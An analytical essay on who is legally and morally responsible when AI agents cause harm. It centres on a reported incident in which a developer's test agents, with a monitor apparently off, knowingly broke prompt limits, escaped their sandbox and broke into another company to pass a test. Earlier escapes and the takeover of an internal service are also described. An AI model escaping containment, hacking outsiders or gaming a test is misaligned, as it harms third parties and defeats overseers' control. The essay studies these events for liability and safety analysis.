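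## When does the law assign liability without proof of intent?

LASST's lawsuit may depend on the word "knowingly", but much of civil law has no such requirement. A driver who hits a cyclist while changing the radio station has to pay for the injury even though he meant no harm. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin want courts to treat AI similarly. They worry that if liability depends on intention and AI programs have none, companies will escape liability by giving work to programs. They want courts to judge the people behind a program by objective standards, such as what a reasonable person would have done in their place.

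Under their proposal, courts would presume that an AI program intends the foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where the law requires a human to have acted with purpose, knowledge or recklessness, the people who design, maintain and use a program would instead be liable for failing to take reasonable care. Existing standards stricter than reasonable care would still apply. For example, a firm that manages clients' money with software would owe them the same duty of loyalty as a firm that employs human advisers.

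The presumption about intention is the weaker part. Ayres and Balkin support it with the rule from the garden-chair case, which covers people who know that a result is substantially certain, but foreseeable results are often much less likely than that. The presumption also adds little, because a careless company would be liable whatever its program intended.

The rest of the argument also doesn't depend on AI systems lacking intentions. Even if the July agents intended, in the functional sense, to break in, OpenAI chose the sandbox and left the monitor off. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) argues that courts can treat some AI conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes, but it would also deny AI systems legal personhood.

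### Objections to dropping intent

A verdict that someone intended harm condemns them more severely than a verdict of carelessness. If courts considered only whether developers took reasonable care, a developer who trained agents to steal data could receive the same judgment as one who forgot to switch on a monitor. Ayres and Balkin partly avoid this problem by keeping the ordinary rules for human users, so someone who prompts a chatbot in order to defame a politician would still count as acting with malice. California juries can also add punitive damages when a plaintiff proves malice, oppression or fraud. Evidence of a developer's intent would therefore still affect the penalty, even if the plaintiff could win without it.

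Ayres and Balkin argue that the best reason for the law to consider a person's actual state of mind is usually to protect liberty. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court required prosecutors to show that a man who sent threatening messages had some awareness of how threatening they were. Without that requirement, fear of prosecution might also stop people from saying lawful things. AI programs have no such liberty to protect, but companies pay the damages, and fear of liability can deter them from useful work, including testing what a model can do before its release.

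How strongly liability would deter developers depends on the legal standard. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan argues for negligence, under which a careful developer pays nothing, over strict liability, under which a developer pays even if it was careful. Strict liability may make developers too cautious, because they would pay for all the harm their models do while collecting only part of the benefit. It may also make them too careless when a disaster would cost more than they own.

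Suppose a developer worth $10 billion runs a 1% risk of a $100 billion disaster and could halve that risk by spending $60 million. The spending is worthwhile for society, since it reduces the expected harm by $500 million. But under strict liability the developer can lose at most $10 billion, so halving the risk saves it only $50 million. Under negligence, if courts accept the precaution as reasonable care, the same spending removes the developer's whole expected loss of $100 million. This assumes courts can tell which precautions were reasonable, an optimistic assumption for such a new technology. Negligence also leaves victims to bear the losses that reasonable care would not have prevented.

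Ramakrishnan warns that liability can discourage companies from looking for dangers and disclosing them. OpenAI let METR read its agents' transcripts, and other companies have probably noticed that LASST's complaint now quotes METR's findings.

### Negligence and foreseeability

Ramakrishnan describes negligence as the one kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers. (A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can sue.) The claimant must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused a kind of harm that the law compensates. Stan (2026) wrote in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* that "nobody is quite sure" who is liable when no human told the agent to do it, but this overstates the uncertainty about negligence.

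Autonomy affects liability because it makes an agent's actions harder to foresee. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that negligence is hard to apply to users, since an agent may make hundreds of decisions after one prompt, but that it will become easier to apply as the risks become better known. A developer that has already seen its agents misbehave has a weaker claim that it could not have foreseen the harm.

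Liability requires only that the defendant could have foreseen the general kind of harm. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers in Edinburgh left a manhole open with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him badly. Nobody could have predicted the explosion, but burns were an obvious risk of leaving lamps near children, so the workers' employer was liable. Likewise, OpenAI did not have to foresee an attack on Hugging Face in particular. By late June, its staff had seen agents reach the internet and take over an internal service, so a reasonable developer would probably have foreseen that the agents might break into somebody's computer.

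American judges often use a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947) to decide whether a precaution was reasonable. A defendant who didn't take the precaution is negligent if its burden is less than the probability of harm without it multiplied by the size of the loss. The monitoring software that OpenAI left off in July would probably have been a small burden to run. But OpenAI's estimate that it would have given early warning was for a later version, so a claimant would have to show that the version available in July would also have helped.

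*Acting with AI* (2026) suggests more specific precautions under a "reasonable agent" standard. Developers would make agents stop for confirmation before legally important steps, such as a large payment or an action that could harm outsiders. One permission prompt at the start would not be enough for agents that run for a long time.

Claimants often cannot know what happened inside a company. Ramakrishnan would therefore let a jury infer carelessness from a clear malfunction, as courts have long done when a barrel falls out of a warehouse onto a passer-by. A model would count as malfunctioning if it did something that would be a serious crime for a human. Inferring carelessness this way is safer than inferring the developer's intent from the agents' goal, because a break-in by agents is some evidence that the developer was careless but hardly evidence that anyone wanted it.

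The kind of harm is a bigger problem for Hugging Face, because negligence law seldom compensates purely financial losses between strangers. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that keeps entering a company's database without damaging it, so that the company has to spend heavily on understanding the threat and protecting itself. Suing for trespass might not help either. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), California's Supreme Court rejected a trespass claim over unwanted emails because they had not damaged or disrupted Intel's computers. Hugging Face could argue that its servers were disrupted, but it would have to prove it.

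Ramakrishnan proposes a new duty for developers to take care not to create and release agents that do what would be a crime or an intentional tort if a human did it. Courts would look at the agent's behaviour to decide whether the duty covers the harm, and at the developer's conduct to decide whether the developer was at fault. They would not need to attribute the agent's goal to the developer.

### When an agent's choice breaks the chain

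A defendant can admit to being careless and still argue that someone else caused the harm. If I leave a pile of dry leaves against your house and a stranger deliberately sets the leaves on fire, many courts would blame the stranger alone, but they would be more likely to blame me if the wind blew a spark onto the pile. Lawyers call the stranger's act an intervening cause. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that a free, deliberate and informed act usually breaks the causal chain between an earlier mistake and the harm.

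OpenAI could argue that its agents broke the chain of causation, as a stranger's free choice can. The agents understood the limits in their prompt, discussed them and went ahead anyway. If a court accepted this as a free choice, the chain might end with the agents. If it saw the break-in as a foreseeable output of a system that OpenAI built and ran, the chain would more likely lead back to OpenAI. The law's treatment of AI systems as property favours the second view.

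But OpenAI could lose even if the court accepted that the agents had chosen freely. A person's crime doesn't break the chain of causation if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct negligent. Ramakrishnan cites a 2008 Florida case in which the court held that anyone keeping anthrax has a duty to guard against its theft and misuse. A thief who kills with stolen anthrax chooses freely to do so, but preventing such killings is the reason for locking it up. Foreseeability therefore matters more than whether an AI agent has free will.

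In California, AB 316, now section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, bars defendants from arguing that the AI system acted autonomously, which is the simplest version of the intervening-cause argument. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) cites no case in which such a defence had worked. Air Canada tried one after its chatbot gave a bereaved passenger wrong information about a discount, arguing that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay $812.02.

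Business groups objected that the bill might exclude any evidence about how an AI system had behaved. Senators amended it in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remained available, according to the California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025). The final law lets defendants dispute causation and foreseeability and argue that others share the fault. OpenAI could still claim that no reasonable developer would have expected the attack, or that the people who left Hugging Face credentials exposed online were partly to blame.

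In practice, the barred defence and the permitted ones may overlap, because evidence that a system acted unpredictably bears on both its autonomy and what its developer could foresee. A court can separate them by asking what the developer could have found out, a question the developer cannot answer by saying that the agents decided to do it.

### Agents as employees

Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for torts that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and supervised them carefully. The claimant must prove that the employee committed a tort within the scope of the job. The employee's autonomy does not excuse the employer. Ayres and Balkin rely on a similar idea when they argue that nobody should owe a lighter duty because they replaced a person with a program.

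Courts would have to extend the rule to cover AI systems, which cannot legally commit torts. Ramakrishnan sees little difficulty when a system does something that would be an intentional tort if a person did it, because a system that pursues ends can have an intention in the relevant sense. Negligence is harder to apply to AI systems. If a model tells someone that a poisonous mushroom is edible because its developer gave it an unreliable database, the model may have acted reasonably on the information it had, but the developer would still be at fault.

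*Governing AI Agents* (2025) also uses the law on principals and their agents to argue that a specialised AI agent should meet a higher standard than a general-purpose one. An agent doing security work, for example, might be held to the standard of a professional tester, who is careful to attack only the systems a client has agreed to. Stricter rules could, however, leave specialised agents to smaller companies with fewer resources to make them safe.

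In American law, whether an act falls within the scope of employment depends partly on the employee's goal. An act falls outside it if it is part of an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. The July agents' goals could therefore affect whether OpenAI is liable, even though they are weak evidence of what OpenAI wanted.

The agents broke into Hugging Face to pass a test that OpenAI had set. A court could reasonably compare them either to a salesman who bribes a customer to meet his quota, which would probably count as part of his job, or to an employee who cheats in a company exam, which benefits only the employee. The second comparison seems closer, since the cheating spoiled the measurement OpenAI wanted.

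### Tigers, dogs and wolves

The law has also long dealt with animals, which act on their own but cannot pay damages. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) notes that a dog remains a legal object however much harm it can do. Someone who keeps a wild animal is traditionally liable for the injuries it causes, even if the cage was strong. The claimant must prove that the defendant kept the animal and that it caused the injury.

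The English case *Behrens v Bertram Mills Circus* (1957) shows that an animal's motives matter little to liability. A small dog barked at a circus elephant, which chased it and knocked over a booth with a woman inside. The elephant was well trained and had no wish to hurt her, but the circus still had to pay. The judge, Patrick Devlin, said that if an escaped tiger gave someone a heart attack by appearing on his bed, it would make no difference that the tiger's intentions were "quite amiable".

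The traditional rule for tame animals requires the owner to have known that the particular animal was dangerous, for instance because it had bitten someone before. California and many other places now hold dog owners liable for a first bite. If courts applied the traditional rule to AI agents, a claimant would have to prove that OpenAI knew its agents tended to behave dangerously, but not that it knew of the attack on Hugging Face. The warnings of May and June would be very useful evidence of that knowledge. But these rules were made for animals and mostly cover physical injury, so a court or legislature would have to extend them.

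Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain at Harvard propose sorting AI agents by how dangerous they are and how firmly they answer to a responsible person. Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026) gives Weinstock's examples:

| | Clear owner | No clear owner |
|---|---|---|
| **Less dangerous** | Pomeranian: Air Canada's chatbot | Fox: an agent that spread rumours about a programmer who had rejected its code |
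| **More dangerous** | Pit bull: a military AI system | Wolf: an agent that empties someone's cryptocurrency wallet |

Each category would have its own rules. For example, a bank's website might block any agent without a digital "collar" identifying its owner. The proposal draws on old English law, including the Charter of the Forest of 1217. The charter required people who kept dogs near royal forests to cut three claws from each dog's forefoot so that it could not chase the king's deer. The closest equivalent for AI would be to remove an agent's dangerous abilities in advance rather than sue its owner after it causes harm.

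*Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes the July attack as one version of the wolf scenario. The agents were dangerous and out of control, but they had an obvious owner, since OpenAI had built them and was running them on its own machines. They were more like a tiger that escapes from a zoo, which still belongs to the zoo. The wolf comparison fits better from the point of view of Hugging Face, which at first did not know whose agents they were. An identifier on the agents would have helped it find out.

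### Defective products

A manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if the claimant can't show who was careless. In the United States, the claimant must prove that a business sold or distributed the product, that it was defective and that the defect caused the injury. An AI system's autonomy is no defence to such a claim, because its unsafe behaviour may be the defect.

American courts have not settled whether software counts as a product, though in 2025 a federal court in Florida let product liability claims go ahead against the maker of a chatbot. Ramakrishnan points out that product liability has a more basic limitation, because a company using its own model internally has not sold or distributed anything. That was OpenAI's position in July, even though one of its two models was also available to the public.

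The European Union's new Product Liability Directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states must apply the directive to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after its sale when they decide whether it is defective. The directive's preamble states that a manufacturer remains liable for harm from a product designed with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour.

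The directive also makes defects easier to prove. Courts must presume a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage or if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence as ordered. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption. In most member states, it can also escape liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone, and not just the manufacturer, to discover the defect. After July, a company would struggle to claim that nobody could have known agents might break into other people's computers.

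Hugging Face could not have used these rules even if they had been in force, because they compensate only individuals and exclude data used for professional purposes. They would be more useful to a family if an AI assistant had destroyed its photographs.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can pursue companies for unfair or deceptive practices without waiting for a victim to sue and without proving that the company meant any harm. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. Some experts who spoke to Johnson suggested that the FTC could treat hacks by AI agents as unfair or deceptive.

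The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, believes companies are responsible for their agents under existing law. In late September, he suggested that developers should be liable when the agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests end up hacking someone, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Zweifel-Keegan quotes his reasoning in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*. Ferguson objected partly to humanlike language. "If someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it," he said, nobody asks what to do about the tool.

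That comparison doesn't fit what happened in July very well, because OpenAI's tools did something they had not been told to do. They were more like a power saw that jumps off its bench. The owner might well be liable for the damage, but because of carelessness or a defect in the saw, not because anyone intended it to cut someone.

Two years earlier, Ferguson had opposed an FTC settlement with Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. He argued that penalising a company because other people might misuse a general-purpose tool would stretch the agency's powers and discourage innovation. His newer position is not necessarily a reversal, because the cases differ. Rytr's customers would have posted the fake reviews, whereas OpenAI was running its agents itself.

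The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents about safety incidents, as Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. Each demand was more than 50 pages long and also covered marketing materials and privacy policies, according to a source cited in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The same source said the FTC planned to send demands to outside AI organisations and make executives testify. Reuters had earlier named METR as one of the organisations that would receive them.

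These reports describe an investigation, not a finding that anyone broke the law. To call the July test unfair, the FTC would need evidence of substantial injury to consumers, but Hugging Face found that the agents had opened only five customer datasets. The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC may also be considering a deception case, in which it would compare the companies' safety promises with what they did.

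### The July attack under each rule

| Route | What the claimant or regulator must prove | Effect of the agents' autonomy | Main obstacle in July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | A lack of reasonable care that caused harm the law compensates | Can make the harm harder to foresee | Hugging Face's known losses seem mostly financial |
| Vicarious liability | A tort within the scope of the agents' work | No excuse, but their goal helps decide the scope | AI systems cannot legally commit torts |
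| Animal rules | The defendant kept a dangerous animal that injured someone | No excuse; it is part of the reason for the rule | The rules cover animals and mostly physical injury |
| Product defect | A defect in a product that caused the injury | Unsafe behaviour can be the defect | OpenAI was using its own models, and the EU rules don't compensate companies |
| FTC unfairness rule | Substantial injury that consumers could not avoid | No excuse | Little known injury to consumers |

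None of the obstacles in the last column is a lack of intent. If the agents had disabled a hospital's computers and a patient had died, the family would have a much stronger negligence claim than Hugging Face has, even though OpenAI's intentions and knowledge would have been the same.

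## Is anyone morally to blame for harm that nobody intended?

The family of that hospital patient could win its case without learning whether anyone had done wrong. On most accounts, people deserve blame for a harm only if they understood enough about what they were doing and had enough control over it. Some philosophers argue that when a machine learns its own behaviour, sometimes nobody meets both conditions. They call this a responsibility gap, because it seems that someone should answer for the harm but there is no suitable person to do so.

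### The argument for a gap

Matthias named the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). With an ordinary machine, he writes, the operator learns from the manual what to expect, and an operator who follows it takes over responsibility from the manufacturer. We blame whoever lit a candle if it burns down a house, but we blame the maker if it explodes.

Learning machines upset this arrangement. Matthias imagines an office elevator that keeps adjusting to the traffic in its building and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will improve overall, but it could not have predicted this wait. The argument runs:

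1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it well enough.
2. Nobody can predict or control a machine well enough if it keeps learning while in use.
3. The machine cannot bear the responsibility itself.
4. So nobody is responsible for some of the harm that such machines do.

The second premise is doubtful. The manufacturer cannot know which passenger will be stranded, but it knows that somebody will be, because a system that learns by trial and error makes mistakes. Matthias replies, correctly, that a statistic about elevators in general does not rule out a particular mistake, but blame seldom requires foreseeing the particular harm. We blame a drunk driver who hits someone, for example, even though he could not have predicted whom he would hit.

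Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, considers a worse case. An autonomous aircraft bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. It has not malfunctioned or misread the scene. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Sparrow asks who should stand trial:

1. It is wrong to fight with a weapon if nobody can justly answer for the deaths it causes.
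2. The programmers cannot, if they were careful and gave fair warning, because an autonomous weapon can make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged.
3. The commander cannot, because the order to fly did not determine the target.
4. The machine cannot, because holding it responsible would mean punishing it, and it cannot suffer.
5. So it is wrong to use such weapons.

The third premise is the weakest. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, points out that a military chain of command already divides responsibility among people at different levels. An officer who puts a known torturer in charge of a prison camp is partly to blame for what happens there, even if the torturer acts freely. This contradicts Sparrow's assumption that if an action really is the agent's own, nobody else can be responsible for it.

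Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make real decisions but are too young to bear full responsibility for them. He concludes that nobody is responsible when these weapons kill civilians. The comparison can also support the view that somebody is responsible. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, of recruiting children under 15 and using them to fight. The judges could condemn that choice without deciding who was responsible for each shot the children fired.

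### The retribution gap

Even if courts make companies pay for the harm their machines do, people may still want to see someone punished. Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), argues that this wish will often go unmet. He cites experiments in which people punished others for breaking a group's rules even when doing so left them worse off, and based the punishment on how much the offender seemed to deserve. As robots do more, they will cause more harm, and people will look for a culprit. But the robots lack the mental capacities that blame requires, and in many cases their makers will have been neither malicious nor reckless.

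Danaher also expects large teams to build most robots, so each member would deserve only a little blame, even for a terrible outcome. Many small faults spread across a team do not make any one member deserve a long prison sentence.

A strict believer in retribution could reply that if nobody deserves punishment, nobody is escaping it, and Danaher accepts this. His concern is that people who want a culprit and cannot find one may pick a scapegoat or lose faith in the courts. He adds that opponents of retribution may see an opportunity to argue for a different approach to crime.

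One way to fill the gap is to announce in advance that senior managers will answer for whatever their company's robots do, as commanders answer for their troops. This is fairer than choosing a culprit afterwards, since the managers can then decide whether to enter the business. But it can still be seriously unjust. After the Second World War, the United States executed the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita for atrocities his troops committed in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he may not have known about the atrocities.

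### Responsibility without blame

Blame is only one kind of responsibility. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes four kinds, each of which AI can weaken.

| Kind of responsibility | What a gap means | The July attack |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Nobody deserves blame for the harm | Depends on who saw the warnings and what they made of them |
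| Moral accountability | People cannot explain to one another what they did and why | Staff could explain their own decisions, but explaining the agents' behaviour took weeks of investigation |
| Public accountability | Citizens cannot get an explanation from a public body | OpenAI is a private company, but the gap could arise if a government ran such agents |
| Active responsibility | People do not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to carry it out | The leaders of the July response did not understand the message board that another team had noticed in May |

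This division shows that a developer can owe people an explanation even if she is not to blame, and that some gaps have little to do with machines that learn. Large organisations have always been able to do harm through many small contributions, none of which looks serious by itself. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands.

However, the division is an incomplete reply to Matthias and Sparrow. If a bereaved family asks who is to blame, even a very good explanation from the company does not answer their question. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that blame has its own uses, because it expresses what victims feel and because people who expect to escape it have less reason to be careful.

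### Blame for the earlier choice

The simplest reply to the gap argument is that people chose to build the system, test it and let it run. We blame a drunk driver for choosing to drive after drinking, even though he had lost control of the car by the time it left the road.

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, describes an engineer who sends out a self-driving vehicle whose behaviour she cannot predict, without trying to identify the risks. The vehicle injures bystanders, and its autonomy obviously does not excuse her. Königs concludes that a responsibility gap can exist only where everyone took proper care and meant no harm. But people who are careful with an ordinary machine are usually blameless too, so he asks what the machine's autonomy is supposed to excuse in such cases. He does not rule out an answer, but thinks that nobody has given one.

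The same reasoning weakens the fear that responsibility gaps will encourage carelessness. If people can still be blamed for carelessness, they have as much reason as before to take care.

Königs' argument assumes that we can say what proper care is. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci question whether we can in their objection to Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who compare AI failures to the collapse of a bridge whose engineers took every reasonable precaution. Engineers have built bridges for centuries and know which precautions are reasonable, but nobody has comparable experience with AI agents. If developers set the standard, they would also be judging themselves. These are good reasons to involve outsiders in deciding what counts as careful, but they don't show that a developer who falls far below any plausible standard is blameless.

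Accounts also differ somewhat on how much blame carelessness deserves. Danaher thinks retribution requires at least gross negligence, so a developer who made an ordinary mistake would not deserve punishment. The developer could still deserve criticism, and perhaps lose her job.

### Is the gap real, and is it a problem?

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a gap, arguing that our practices of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to cover new kinds of machine. They probably are, but that flexibility can also make it easier to blame the wrong person. If people always found someone to blame, they would close Danaher's gap, but only by creating the scapegoats he fears.

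Danaher's later paper, *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. People sometimes face choices in which every option is terrible, such as which of two patients gets the last ventilator, and handing the decision to a machine could spare them some of the burden. This may be right for ventilators, though a patient's family might feel abandoned if a machine made the decision. The argument doesn't apply to the July attack, because nobody at OpenAI was trying to escape a tragic choice.

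Some apparent responsibility gaps may be gaps in what outsiders know. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes treating these "epistemic" gaps separately from misplaced control. Much of the uncertainty about July seems to be of this kind. Somebody at OpenAI may well deserve blame, but the public has not seen the messages that would show who.

### Humans and machines as collaborators

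Another way to avoid the responsibility gap is to deny that the machines act on their own. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, accepts that automated cars and military robots have a fairly sophisticated kind of agency, but argues that they exercise it in collaboration with humans, who start, supervise and manage the work. Responsibility then falls mainly on the humans, much as it would on someone supervising a junior colleague.

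This account fits a person riding in a self-driving car better than it fits OpenAI in July. OpenAI started the test but left its monitor off, and the agents were collaborating mostly with one another. Nyholm could answer that a manager who fails to supervise is still the manager. That answer is convincing, but it bases the blame on a neglected duty to supervise. The idea of collaboration then adds little to the simpler idea that people should watch over powerful things they have started.

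Burgess (2026) wrote *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* after reports of agents escaping containment. Burgess assigns each decision to whichever part of a system could have refused to act, and gives ultimate responsibility to the agent's owner, but also warns that an agent's decision may have no traceable connection to any particular human. An owner can be the right party to repair the damage without deserving blame for it.

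### The moral crumple zone

People looking for a human to blame often choose whoever was closest to the machine. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this position a moral crumple zone. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the human operator absorbs the blame and protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which many people at first blamed on operator error. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel suggested that it was closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators did make mistakes, but they were relying on misleading instruments that other people had designed. Prosecutors' decision to charge the safety driver after the Uber crash in Arizona raises the same worry.

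Recent research suggests that AI is putting office workers in this position too. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) describes a study by Christine Lee, Bilge Mutlu and Min Kyung Lee, who interviewed 16 American workers in healthcare, finance and management. In some jobs, an AI system made decisions, such as whether to grant a loan, and the worker had to defend them. One said, "I'm the person sitting in front of the customer." The sample is small, and the researchers chose it for contrast, so the study shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

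AI agents can make blame harder to assign, because a task may pass through several models and tools before anything goes wrong. A paper in the journal *Digital Society* calls the result a "responsibility cascade", in which responsibility diminishes from one step to the next. Companies may respond by naming one employee who is accountable for each agent. MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group recommended in September 2026 that organisations name a human for every decision, but also that they govern the whole system, including its developers. SmarterArticles points out that naming a person is much easier than governing the whole system.

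Naming someone as responsible is fair only if that person understands the system and has the power to stop it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci similarly want organisations to ensure that, for each significant action a system takes, at least one person understands the system's limits, knows that they may have to answer for the action and is able to play that role.

The on-call staff who let the run of 27 June continue are the people at OpenAI most at risk of becoming a crumple zone, where they take blame that others should share. They knew something important and made a poor decision, so they deserve some of the blame, but blaming them alone would protect whoever designed the test.

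### What people owe without fault

In "Moral Luck" (1976), the philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel something that even a very sorry bystander would not, because he was the one who did it. Williams called this feeling agent-regret. Friends will rightly tell the driver that he was not to blame, but they would think less of him if he agreed too quickly.

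Unlike guilt, agent-regret does not involve believing that one did wrong, but it can still give someone a reason to act. The driver may want to visit the child's parents or do something for them, even if no court would order it.

Susan Wolf, in "The Moral of Moral Luck" (2001), compared two equally careless drivers, only one of whom kills a child. She thought they deserve the same blame, since only luck separates them, but that the one who killed the child should respond differently. Wolf described a virtue of taking responsibility for the results of one's actions, including those that go beyond one's fault. A guest who breaks a vase despite being perfectly careful shows this virtue by offering to replace it. It would be rather cold of the guest not to offer, even though the host would be unkind to demand the money.

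Developers could show the same virtue by helping victims, explaining what happened and paying for repairs before anyone proves negligence. A company may not be able to feel regret, but its staff can, and they can make the company act on it. However, people can also use the language of blameless regret to avoid admitting fault. A careless driver does this by speaking only of a tragic accident, and a company can do it by announcing that it "takes responsibility" while refusing to say what it did wrong.

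Some philosophers think that people can choose to accept more responsibility than this. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of high standing could sign a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever a military robot does. Maximilian Kiener, in *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, objects to taking on blame and punishment in this way and proposes that people instead take on a duty to answer for the harm. Kiener's proposal seems better, because a volunteer can promise to explain the harm and make amends but does not become guilty by volunteering.

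### With and without warning signs

A developer's agents might commit a break-in that she neither wanted nor foresaw. She had tested the sandbox, monitored the agents and asked outsiders to look for weaknesses, and she had no reason to expect what happened. Matthias would find a responsibility gap here. Königs would say that the gap, if there is one, need not worry us much. Both could agree that she deserves no blame. Their disagreement matters less than it appears to, because she still owes the victims an explanation and probably some help. She also has a new duty because she now knows what her agents can do.

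Other developers can easily claim the same innocence without having taken this developer's precautions. Königs' negligent engineer did not foresee the injuries either, because she never tried to. Whether failing to foresee harm excuses a developer therefore depends on how hard she tried to foresee it.

A second developer had seen her agents escape onto the internet and take over an internal service, but ran the next test with the same weaknesses. Like the first developer, she did not want a break-in. None of the arguments for a gap applies to her, because she could have stopped the test or strengthened the sandbox. Even Danaher's demanding standard allows retribution against a reckless person. How much she deserves depends on whether she understood that outsiders were at risk or honestly mistook the escapes for a minor bug.

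As a company, OpenAI looks like the second developer, but its warnings were spread among people who each saw only part of the problem, and some of them may resemble the first developer. The harm is still blameworthy, because somebody is responsible for how an organisation handles its warnings. Blaming only the company may not satisfy people. Danaher recalls that after the 2008 financial crisis, much of the public wanted individual bankers punished and was unhappy with fines for their banks. In OpenAI's case, whoever decided to run the tests without the monitor had more control over the outcome than the staff on call, and so has more to explain.

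## How do accident investigators explain harm without looking for a culprit?

Accident investigators would also ask why OpenAI ran its July tests without the monitor, but to prevent the next accident rather than to decide who deserves blame. They look for contributing factors, the conditions that made the accident possible or more likely, whether or not anyone was at fault for them.

If a nurse gives a patient the wrong drug because two bottles look alike, dismissing her doesn't prevent the next nurse from making the same mistake. Blame also makes witnesses less willing to say what happened. A pilot who expects a lawsuit has good reason not to admit that he misread a dial, and often nobody else can report it.

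### Keeping the findings out of court

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents and recommends ways to prevent them. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), its report on a fatal crash in Arizona, opens with a notice that the agency does not assign fault or blame. Congress has kept accident investigation separate from liability since 1938, at first only for aviation. Under *Title 49* of the U.S. Code, nobody may use any part of an NTSB accident report in a lawsuit for damages over that accident. Otherwise, airlines, manufacturers and victims' lawyers would all have a financial stake in the wording of each report.

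The rule covers only the report in which the board gives its own conclusions, including the probable cause. The federal regulations in eCFR's *§ 835.2 Definitions* distinguish this from a factual report, which lawyers can use. A widow's lawyer can therefore tell the jury how long the skid marks were, but can't cite the NTSB's conclusions about the driver. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a case in which one side argued that it was only using facts from an investigation. The court still threw out the board's report and the parts of an expert's opinion that relied on it.

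The rule also applies only to damages suits, so it does not stop a prosecutor from reading a report or a newspaper from presenting the probable cause as a verdict.

### From falling dominoes to failures of control

In the 1930s, the American safety engineer Herbert Heinrich pictured an accident as a row of five falling dominoes, one of which was "fault of the person". *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* (Wong and Pawlicki, 2025) points out that four of the five dominoes directed attention mainly to the worker.

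In 1990, the psychologist James Reason compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese, with holes that open, close and move. An accident happens when the holes line up. Some holes are active failures, such as a technician's slip just before the accident. Others are latent conditions, such as poor training or a badly designed machine, which may have been there for years. Reason thought latent conditions deserved more attention because a single one can cause many different slips.

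Adding another slice of defence can help less than expected. Wong and Pawlicki explain that when a backup catches a mistake, people rarely notice that the main defence has failed. Several defences can also fail for the same reason. A cancer clinic might have a second physicist check every treatment plan, but if the clinic is overbooked, both physicists will be rushed and may miss the same error.

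Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer, described in 1997 how defences wear away, a process he called drift. People look for ways to save effort and money, and usually nothing bad happens. A warehouse driver skips a brake check on a busy day, then on most days, while his manager cuts the time allowed for checks that nobody seems to need. Both decisions make sense locally, but together they push the warehouse towards the limit of what is safe.

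In *Safety III*, the American engineer Nancy Leveson (2020) groups the domino and Swiss cheese models together as models of a linear chain of failures. But an accident can happen when no component has failed. The Mars Polar Lander probably crashed in 1999 because its software registered a brief signal from the unfolding legs as a landing and shut off the engines. The legs and the software both worked as their designers intended.

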